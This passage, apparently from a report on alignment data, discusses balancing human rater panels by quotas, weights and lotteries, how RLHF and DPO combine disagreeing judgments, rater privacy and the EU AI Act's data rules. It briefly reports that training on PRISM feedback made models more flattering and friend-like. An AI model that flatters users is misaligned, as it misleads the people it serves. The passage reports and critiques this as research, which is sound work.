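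A quota could balance the original pool by keeping all 50 people from B and 50 of the 150 from A, but the resulting panel of 100 is less informative than the weighted 200. A developer who sets the quota before recruiting can instead hire 100 people from each group without losing any information. Weights are best used for the imbalances that remain after recruitment.

Quotas usually apply to one trait at a time, so a panel can meet all of them and still be missing some combinations of traits. If the quotas for a panel of 100 are 50 women and 50 people over 60, a panel where every woman is over 60 and every man is younger meets both. The developer would then have no older men or younger women, and could not tell the effect of age from the effect of gender. Quotas for every combination would prevent this, but as the number of traits grows, they quickly require more people than the pool contains.

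A developer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each rater or to each comparison. If one rater makes 500 comparisons and another makes 20, ordinary training gives the first rater 25 times as much influence, regardless of any quotas. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made gives every rater equal influence.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Sana and colleagues applied these ideas to PRISM with a method they call DemPO. They borrowed it from citizens' assemblies, in which organisers draw ordinary people by lot, within quotas, to discuss a public question. Their target population was American adults, and they set quotas for seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population. If half of all adults are women, for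 instance, a panel of 145 needs between 66 and 79 of them. The researchers chose 145 because no larger panel could meet all the quotas. They did not limit the number of people who answered "other" or "prefer not to say".

Many panels satisfy such quotas, so an algorithm called LEXIMIN sets up a lottery among them. It maximizes the lowest chance any rater has of being picked, then the second lowest, and so on. Two raters who match on all seven attributes get the same chance.

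Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. In the first, they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is low when the model favours the answers that the raters chose. If Lᵢ is the average loss on rater i's comparisons and the panel has k members, then

panel loss = (1/k) × Σ Lᵢ, summed over the panel

In the second, they kept every rater and used each one's chance of selection, πᵢ, as a weight:

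weighted loss = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ, summed over the whole pool

Drawing a panel by lottery is closely related to weighting the raters. Rater i sits on the panel with probability πᵢ, so the average panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw is exactly the weighted loss. In the earlier example, a lottery for a panel of 50 from each group would pick each member of A with a probability of one third and each member of B with certainty. The weights of 0.67 and 2 have the same one-to-three ratio.

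The experiment compared five versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was the unmodified base model, and the other four were trained with DPO on feedback from all the PRISM raters equally, all of them with weights, PRISM's own representative American subset, or the lottery panel. Each trained version received 3,538 updates, so the smaller data sets were repeated many more times.

To test them, Sana and colleagues used the 75 clauses that the American public had helped write for Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, and all five models answered them. GPT-5.2 then ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers shuffled before each ranking. In the table, first place earns four points and last place earns none.

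| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

The panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8 per cent of the time and the American-subset model 57.6 per cent of the time. The weighted model beat the full-pool model 52.0 per cent of the time. The order was the same under all six ways of combining the rankings and with two smaller Llama models.

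The weighted model gained two points over an even split, while the panel gained nearly twelve. This gap casts doubt on Sana and colleagues' conclusion that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values. Weighting is meant to achieve the same representativeness as the average panel, so if representativeness explained the panel's lead, the weighted model should have made most of the same gain.

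Something else about the panel probably helped. The panel was drawn only once, and those 145 people may have been good raters. Or the many passes over a small data set may have suited the test, which would also explain why the American subset came second. The researchers partly checked the effect of repeated passes by retraining the two small-data models with fewer updates, stopping when they had changed as much as the others. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little, but the model still went through the panel's comparisons about twelve times. A better check would be to draw several panels with the quotas and several groups of 145 without them, then train a model on each. If the models trained on the quota panels consistently did better, representativeness would be the likely reason.

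Part of the weighted model's small gain may come from reducing the influence of the busiest raters rather than from demographics. The panel and weighted versions give each rater an equal say, while the full-pool version appears to count each comparison equally.

The panel was also less American than its quotas would lead readers to expect. Only 56 of the 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were in Britain. A married Christian graduate in Leeds can count toward the same quotas as one in Ohio, but may want something different from an AI model. The American subset matched the target country better and still lost, so it is hard to argue that matching the population produced the result.

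Finally, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its repeated rankings agreed well with each other, which shows that it is consistent but not that Americans would agree with it. The test may also have been poorly suited to showing the benefits of a balanced panel, because Huang and colleagues kept only clauses that both of their opinion groups supported, and a representative panel should matter most where groups disagree.

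### Training on one group's feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the choice of raters changes a model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers to questions about gender and rated each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes given instructions such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

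About three people rated each answer, and on 85 per cent of the answers they did not all give the same rating. Some of the disagreement followed group lines:

- Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 21 per cent lower odds for stereotypical bias.
- Conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 28 per cent higher odds for sensitivity.
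- Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants for emotional awareness, and 58 per cent higher odds for sensitivity.
- People aged 51 to 60 had 41 per cent lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness.

The paper's summary describes the first figure as men rating answers "18% less toxic", which overstates the difference. If women had an even chance of calling an answer toxic, 18 per cent lower odds would give men a 45 per cent chance, a gap of five points. The 44 per cent higher odds would raise an even chance to 59 per cent. Ali and colleagues made 70 such comparisons and found seven significant differences, where chance alone would produce three or four. Several of the seven, but not all, would pass a stricter test. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

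The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. Training on a group's toxicity ratings did not detectably change emotional awareness, nor did training on its emotional awareness ratings detectably change toxicity.

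The choice of raters changes a model slightly. The direction of the change is harder to interpret because an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the models for emotional awareness. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users even if GPT-4o-mini gave it a lower score. To find out, the researchers would have to bring members of each group back to rate the trained models. Without those ratings, the result can't show that any group's feedback is better.

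### Finer scales and disagreement

How the judgments were recorded mattered more than who gave them. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings in three forms. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original five-point scale, by 0.225 when they merged the ratings into three categories, and by 0.198 with only "agree" and "disagree". The two-way version also dropped the neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may be partly due to having less data. A developer can collect ratings on a finer scale and merge them later, but can't recover the finer ratings from merged ones.

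Another experiment compared five ways to handle raters who disagree about an answer.

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53 per cent better than a majority vote. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The comparison is not quite fair, because keeping every rating leaves about three times as many ratings as a majority vote, and keeping only unanimous answers discards most of the data. The result for averaging is more convincing, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer yet did almost as well as keeping them all. If one person in three finds an answer toxic, that judgment still affects the average but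 is lost in a majority vote.

A model can become less toxic without matching the population more closely, and a model trained on every rating might still not reflect what a minority said. But a developer who stores each rating separately, with a code for the rater, can later try any method of combining them.

A final experiment trained models for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. A developer who changes the raters and the algorithm at once could easily mistake the algorithm's effect for an effect of the raters.

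### How well demographics predict a judgment

Quotas and weights rely on people who share a trait making similar judgments, at least on average. If religion divides opinion on a question and gender does not, a panel balanced by gender can still give the wrong answer.

People disagreed a lot within each group that Ali and colleagues studied. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country, and that the country a person lived in explained little of the variation. PRISM also found that people who asked models the same question rated the answers differently. In one such group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of whether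 God exists.

Some traits do correlate with what people want. In an exploratory analysis of the instructions in PRISM, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a friendly, caring model. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Differences of this size can shift a panel's average, but they are a weak basis for guessing what an individual wants.

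Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such guesses in *PRISM-X*. They invited the PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and the third also learned a small set of numbers for each person from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the user. For some participants the description contained only demographics, and for others it also included a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings.

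People liked the described-user model least. On a 100-point scale, it scored 3.6 points below the ordinary model, while the personally trained model scored 5.8 points above the ordinary one. Versions with only demographics averaged 52, and versions with the summary averaged 59. The described-user model's shorter answers explain much of its low score, so the experiment doesn't prove that demographic information is harmful. The results do show that a model can't simply infer what people want from their age, gender and job.

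Tailoring the model to each person added only 1.5 points to the gain from training on everyone's pooled ratings. Either most of what people want from an assistant is common to nearly everyone, or half a dozen conversations per person are too few to learn individual preferences.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, stated values and instructions for AI. Its overall ranking of the four models nearly matched the real people's. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. GPT-4o may have made poor use of the profiles, and another model might do better. For now, a developer who replaces missing raters with simulated ones risks getting a plausible average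 from simulated people whose preferences don't match those of the real individuals.

Demographic weights can still be useful, because they correct a group's share of the total without requiring predictions about individuals. But the weaker the link between the trait and people's judgments, the less the correction helps. It also assumes that the group's members in the pool resemble those outside it. A 75-year-old who does paid surveys online may have little in common with one who has never used a computer, and giving the first a weight of 4 will not add the second's views.

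Raters can also share a preference that is bad for them. Training on PRISM made the models more flattering and more inclined to act as a friend, and participants rated both highly even when the answers weren't longer than others. Balancing the panel would not remove a bias that every group has, so developers need to test for flattery separately.

### Recruiting by values instead

A developer who wants a panel to match a population's values could set quotas on the values themselves. To match the Czech answers to the World Values Survey question about the duty to care for an ill parent, a panel of 150 would need 24 people who strongly agree, 60 who agree, 44 who neither agree nor disagree and 22 who disagree. The developer would ask the same question during recruitment and close each group when it was full.

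This guarantees that people who reject the duty are represented, whatever their age or religion. It would also suit questions about AI that divide people in ways that censuses don't record. Among the PRISM participants who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not.

Value quotas have problems of their own. They need a reliable survey of the population's values, which exists for few topics and is even rarer for small communities. Applicants can lie about their opinions to get a paid place or to influence the model. Somebody must also choose which questions to set quotas on, because a panel that matches the country on family duty may not match it on immigration. Setting quotas on twenty questions at once would require an enormous pool of applicants.

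Demographic quotas also have benefits that value quotas can't provide. Older rural women may trust a panel more if it includes older rural women, and those members may notice problems in an answer that nobody else would. Experience also differs from opinion, so a panel on elder care needs people who have cared for a parent as well as people with views on whether children should do so.

A sensible compromise is for the developer to recruit by the few traits most closely linked to the subject, then ask everyone five or ten questions from an existing survey. If the panel's answers differ from the population's, the developer can recruit more people with the underrepresented views or give their feedback more weight. The developer should leave some questions out of the weighting and use them to check whether the panel is representative in other ways, because a panel weighted to match the population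 on a question will match on that question regardless. PRISM, Community Alignment and DemPO all balanced their raters by demographics, so it is still unclear how well value quotas work in practice.

### What recording traits costs the raters

Every method of balancing a panel requires information about its members, and some of that information is sensitive regardless of its legal status. DemPO required each rater's religion, ethnicity and marital status, and value quotas would also require raters' opinions.

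Removing names only partly protects raters' privacy. Seven traits with four categories each make 16,384 possible combinations, more than the 1,394 raters in DemPO's pool, so many raters would probably have a combination that no one else in the pool shares. Someone who knew a colleague's age, job and religion might find that colleague's record and read what they told a chatbot about abortion. A very large weight can also identify a rater, because it marks them as a member of a rare group.

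Kirk and colleagues tried to protect the privacy of PRISM's participants by replacing their identities with codes, searching the conversations for personal details, letting people decline to answer questions about themselves, and banning users of the data from trying to identify anyone. They acknowledge that a risk remains, because they asked people to discuss controversial subjects and then published the conversations.

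People should be allowed to decline to state a trait, but this weakens the correction. DemPO puts no limits on people who decline. If members of a persecuted religion are the most likely to withhold their religion, the panel may contain too few or too many of them, and no one could tell.

A developer can reduce the risk by recording only the traits that the quotas use, in broad categories such as ten-year age bands. The recruitment company can keep the traits and send the developer only a code and a weight for each rater. An outside auditor could then use the company's computers to check the traits against the quotas. Free-text answers need more care than tick boxes, because people reveal things in them that they weren't asked about.

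Deleting the link between the codes and the raters' identities is the strongest protection, but it stops a developer from going back to a group to find out whether a model trained on its feedback serves it well. Kirk, Liu and colleagues could ask PRISM's raters what they thought of the trained models only because they had kept a way to contact them. They asked for consent again before joining the new answers to the old. The developer should decide before recruitment how long to keep the link and who will hold it, and tell the raters before they answer the first question.

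## Combining judgments that disagree

A developer could recruit raters who mirror the Czech population exactly and still train a model that sides with the majority almost every time the raters disagree. The data would include the minority's judgments in the right proportion, but the way training combines judgments would leave them with almost no effect on the model's answers.

### From 60 per cent to 98 per cent

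Suppose a daughter asks what to do about her ailing mother. Answer A tells her to take her mother in, and answer B sets out the options and leaves the choice to her. A representative panel compares the two, and 60 per cent prefer A.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first gives each answer a score, called a reward. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the gap between two rewards to the share of raters who prefer one of the answers:

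share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

With plenty of data, the fitted gap reproduces the panel's split exactly:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405

Nothing is lost so far, because anyone who knows the gap can work back to 60 per cent. The trouble starts when the developer trains the assistant to earn high rewards. Without any restraint, the best strategy is to give A every time, even if only 51 per cent of the panel preferred it. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers drift away from those of the model it started as, mainly to stop training from exploiting mistakes in the rewards. A strong penalty keeps the assistant close to its old answers, and a weak one lets the rewards dominate. The best compromise is

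new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty strength)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the old odds are 1. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives A about 98 per cent of the time. With a strength of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and it gives A 60 per cent of the time. The starting model matters too:

| Share of A before training | Share of A after, strength 1 | Share of A after, strength 0.1 |
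|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, conclude that the trained model reproduces the panel's shares only if the penalty strength is 1 and the starting model gives every answer equally often. No real language model meets the second condition. When they drew pairs of answers from two small models, the starting model usually put nearly all its probability on one answer of the pair, perhaps because longer texts are less probable. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority's answer practically vanishes even though the rewards reflect the raters' preferences perfectly. DPO aims to produce the same trained model as RLHF.

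The formula describes the result of running training to completion. Training often stops earlier, which weakens the effect, and in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments PPO barely changed some stances. Still, the formula gives one explanation for why Liu, Xu and colleagues' models were more lopsided than their training data.

### Why a majority can lose

When raters compare more than two answers, the rewards can also rank the answers in an order that a majority would reject. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that rewards fitted to pooled judgments rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other answers.

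Suppose the developer adds answer C, which tells the daughter to find a nursing home. Sixty per cent of the panel rank the answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest fitted reward, about 0.3 above A's, although 60 per cent of the panel think A is the best answer. With a penalty strength of 0.1, an assistant that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving B about 20 times as often as A. Before C was added to the list, the same panel preferences would have led it to give A 58 times as often as B.

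*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. This may be a good outcome, but critics say it rewards blandness.

The result depends on which answers happen to be on the list, and that is harder to defend. If the model that writes the candidates produced four near-identical versions of A, each version would win 54 per cent of its comparisons on average and B would win 52 per cent, so A would lead again. Language models often paraphrase themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that sets of model-written answers mostly take similar positions. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be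 to count as close.

Many developers reduce the raters' judgments on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the rewards. This produces a different voting rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win. A beats both B and C, so A comes first and the 40 per cent have no effect on the ranking. Ali and colleagues' results on toxicity already favoured keeping every rating over using majority votes.

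The reward model itself can also cause failures. The Borda result assumes that every answer can have its own reward, but a real reward model must score millions of answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The proof covers simple reward models, and later work extended it to richer ones.

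### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families. If the company trains the chatbot on all users' comparisons of its answers, it will mention the grant less. That spares most users a moment's irritation, but a poor student may lose the chance to get a degree. The training misses this difference in stakes because the comparisons record which answer each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

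Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much damage this can do. They give each person a satisfaction between 0 and 1 with each answer, and define distortion as

distortion = best possible average satisfaction ÷ average satisfaction with the trained model

They take the worst case over all possible populations. The result depends on how sharply people's choices follow their satisfaction. If s stands for that sharpness, the chance that someone picks x over y is

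1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (satisfaction with x − satisfaction with y)))

At a sharpness of 5, a person who is fully satisfied with one answer and not at all with the other picks the one they prefer 99 per cent of the time. Someone whose satisfaction with the two answers differs by only 0.1 picks the one they prefer 62 per cent of the time. The first person's preference is ten times as strong, but they are only about 1.6 times as likely to choose the answer they prefer.

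The college example fits this pattern. Suppose a fifth of users are poor students who get a satisfaction of 1 from the answer about grants and 0 from any other. The rest get 0 from the grants answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The grants answer then wins 99 per cent of the poor students' comparisons and 38 per cent of everyone else's, or 50 per cent overall. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly, so the totals give no reason to choose the grants answer. Yet its average satisfaction is 0.2, and every other answer's is 0.08. If there are many other answers, the developer will almost certainly pick one of them and deliver 40 per cent of the possible satisfaction.

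Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(s ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−s) ÷ (1 − e^−s)

At a sharpness of 5 this is about 2.5, the same ratio as in the example. Standard training without a penalty has a worse guarantee, between 2.5 and 6.4. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with sharpness, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no limit. The rewards are most accurate for the answers that raters saw most often. If the starting model rarely produces those answers, the penalty keeps them rare, and the assistant has to choose among answers that the rewards may rank in the wrong order.

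Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It does not use rewards, and instead looks for a mix of answers that raters would choose at least half the time against any other mix. Such guarantees describe the worst case, so real populations may do much better under any method. The guarantee also concerns average satisfaction, so it offers a minority little protection. In the three-answer example, Nash learning without a penalty would always give A, which 40 per cent of the panel rank last.

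Asking each rater for a little more information would help. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person, if kept linked to that person, can reveal how opinions are spread through the population, though only if those opinions have a fairly simple structure. Ratings on a scale, such as PRISM's sliders, record strength of feeling directly, but they give raters a reason to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. She can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants, by rating the answer 0 instead of 3. The median would be 6 either way, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating, but it ignores how strongly the minority feels.

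### Errors and differences in values

When raters split 60/40 between responses A and B, standard training treats them as one typical rater who slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by accident. The same data could come from a panel in which 60 per cent firmly want A and 40 per cent firmly want B. Giving A 98 per cent of the time is sensible if the votes for B were accidents, because nearly everyone would choose A if they were careful, but if the disagreement is real, 40 per cent of people will almost never get the response they want.

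Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling is harmless when the disagreement is random and affects every answer alike, because the rewards then rank answers in the same order as average satisfaction. A developer should find out what kind of disagreement the data contain before choosing how to combine it. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 per cent in two well-known projects that used trained raters.

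Asking the same raters to repeat some comparisons a few weeks later gives an estimate of how often they make careless mistakes. If people slip 10 per cent of the time, they will contradict themselves in about 18 per cent of repeated comparisons (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and two people who hold the same view will disagree just as often. If different raters disagree 40 per cent of the time, slips explain less than half of that disagreement.

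Some disagreement comes from the instructions raters are given. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data combine comparisons by raters who looked for the more helpful answer with comparisons by raters who looked for the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that produce a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The answers themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data and 53 per cent for the two combined. The drop shows that disagreement has a hidden cause but doesn't identify it. Here the cause was the two sets of instructions, and a developer could fix the problem by labelling each comparison with the instructions used.

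Other disagreements are about facts. One rater may reject the nursing-home answer because she thinks children owe their parents care, and another because he believes that homes in his region are unsafe. The developer can check the second objection. Asking raters for a short reason, as Community Alignment did, helps to tell such objections apart. Conitzer and colleagues point to research suggesting that combining many people's votes tends to give accurate answers to factual questions, but where good evidence exists, the developer should use it instead of a vote. Xiao and colleagues want a model to give each answer as often as people do only when a question has no single correct answer, so a model shouldn't deny the moon landing 10 per cent of the time because 10 per cent of raters believe it was faked.

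A disagreement that persists after people have seen the same evidence, understood the instructions and repeated their judgment is probably about values. This is more likely still if people divide by a trait such as religion or experience of caring for someone, but values can also differ between people who share every recorded trait. Developers should be careful with routine quality checks that drop raters who often disagree with the majority, because checks that remove careless workers from arithmetic tasks will remove people with minority views from questions about family duty. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same worry about "correcting" people's judgments for psychological biases, since someone could use the corrections to discard inconvenient feedback.

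### Rules for disagreements about values

A developer who keeps the whole spread of ratings can score an answer by its worst plausible rating instead of its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, requests written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of cases. A model that scored answers by the bottom hundredth of the spread did so in 13.4 per cent, but it was slightly worse at recognising the more helpful answer to ordinary requests (66.2 per cent against 68.2). The improvement on jailbreaks came from using the low end of the spread, since the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1 per cent of cases when it used the average. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train an assistant on them.

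This rule favours whoever objects most strongly. That is often right for safety, but on contested moral questions a small group could block any answer it strongly dislikes.

Conitzer and colleagues propose, but did not test, a design that stores each rater's traits with the ratings and trains a model to predict how a person with given traits would rate any answer. The developer would then simulate a panel that matches the population, combine the predicted ratings by a published rule, and use the result as the reward.

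Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different tastes and trained a single reward model on both. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained two reward models and repeatedly reassigned each user to the one that better predicted their choices. After four rounds, every user was in the right group.

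Real people are harder to sort, as GPT-4o's poor guesses about individual PRISM participants showed. The design also needs sensitive personal data, and its effect depends on how the groups are weighted. If groups count in proportion to their size, the majority still dominates. If each group counts equally, Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting one viewpoint into two groups increases its influence even though nobody has changed their opinion.

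**Protecting the worst-off group.** Chakraborty and colleagues used their separate reward models in MaxMin-RLHF, a method that finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each training step and adjusts the assistant to raise that reward. They compared this with ordinary training in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The figures are how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

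| Pair of groups | Larger group, ordinary training | Larger group, MaxMin | Smaller group, ordinary training | Smaller group, MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% | 54.5% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% | 57.8% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

The smaller group gained 10 to 15 points in each of the three pairs, and the larger group lost nothing. These results involved no human ratings. With only 50 test requests, each figure could be off by about 14 points, so the consistency across pairs is more convincing than any single result.

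The finding that the majority loses nothing probably won't hold when values conflict. In a smaller experiment by the same team, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But an assistant can't tell a daughter both that she has a duty and that she has none. When interests conflict, the rule can let a group of 1 per cent decide what everyone gets.

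It also needs a way to tell who is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave every prediction about that group unchanged but make the group look better off. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, and that choice can determine the outcome.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the assistant that scores best in training gives each answer in the proportion that the rewards imply. Their first version damaged the writing. In one small model, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, rose from about 7 to 2,344. They then limited the bonus to answers that were already fairly likely under the starting model. On Llama-2-7B with a strength of 1, this reduced the mismatch between the assistant and the rewards from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 would be perfect. But perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and answers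 became more than twice as long.

The mismatch score compares the assistant with the reward model, not with people, so mistakes in the rewards remain. The rule represents each view in proportion to its support, so, like any method that matches a distribution, it suits a survey simulator better than an adviser. Halpern and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which a small set of reward models together reproduces how raters split on each pair of answers. The developer can then show users several answers side by side, or pick the reward model that best fits what a user has asked for.

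Multiplying people's satisfaction scores instead of adding them favors answers that opposed groups accept. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody a satisfaction of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both answers average 2, but multiplying the scores of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the first wins. Huang and colleagues used this idea to select clauses for the public constitution, and the resulting model was less biased but slightly further from the public's political opinions.

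The rule favours moderates and whichever groups the developer decides to treat as opposed. A group that rejects everything has a veto, because 95 per cent support in one group and 10 per cent in the other give a score of only 0.095. The rule also needs more than one comparison per person, because an even split on a single comparison could mean that the panel is indifferent or that it is bitterly divided. For the daughter, the rule would probably choose B, which helps her only if B describes the opposing views instead of playing down their differences.

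### What voting theory can settle

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should take these rules from social choice theory, which has studied them for decades, instead of inventing them ad hoc or leaving them hidden in a training formula. They expect three benefits: a fairer system, better answers to factual questions, and wider public acceptance. Their own example shows how much the choice matters. Twenty-three people rank three answers as follows:

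| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting methods each choose a different answer here. The Borda count puts C first, even though 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C. Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, counts again, and elects A. Ranked pairs starts from the majority preference on each pair. These preferences form a circle, because 12 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The method drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and puts B first.

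The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid all such trouble. He required a rule to work whatever people's rankings are, produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two answers using only people's opinions of those two. With three or more answers, the only rule that meets all four requirements is to let one person decide everything. Most voting rules fail the last requirement. The Borda count fails it in the daughter's case, where adding C reversed the order of A and B. A later theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. A paid rater who makes a few dozen comparisons has little reason to try this, but a campaign group would have a reason if it knew the rule and its members could sign up as raters.

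Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so ratings that record strength of feeling can avoid it, but only if one person's 6 means the same as another's, which nobody can check directly. Choosing randomly among answers avoids some of the other problems but brings back luck. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several systems so that groups that disagree can use different ones. That works for communities that can live with separate assistants, but not for a welfare office that must treat all claimants alike.

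The theorems show what each rule gives up, not that all rules are equally bad, and a developer can measure how often that matters. A developer who has kept the separate ratings can run several rules on the same data and list the questions on which they choose different answers. Where the rules agree, the choice between them makes no practical difference. For the other questions, someone has to decide whether the majority, the average or the worst-off group should prevail, and it is better to publish that decision before anyone knows which answers will win.

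## Legal duties, records and the authority to decide

The main laws on training data don't require developers to publish the rule they use to combine people's judgments. The European Union's laws are meant to make systems accurate and prevent them from discriminating, while China's are meant to keep out content that its government bans. The United States government sets conditions for the models it buys, and California wants the public to know what data developers used.

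### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Cooley, a law firm, these include systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The Act's list also includes systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits, so it would cover the welfare program that Dong and colleagues asked about. The list would not normally cover a general assistant that a daughter asks about her mother.

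Article 10 governs the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use. Developers must examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are meant to measure, which harmful biases they may contain, and what is missing.

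The article does not define "sufficiently representative". A miniature of the population and a coverage sample could both qualify, though they can produce different models. In its non-binding summary above the legal text, the Commission leaves out the qualifiers and asks for data that are representative and free of errors.

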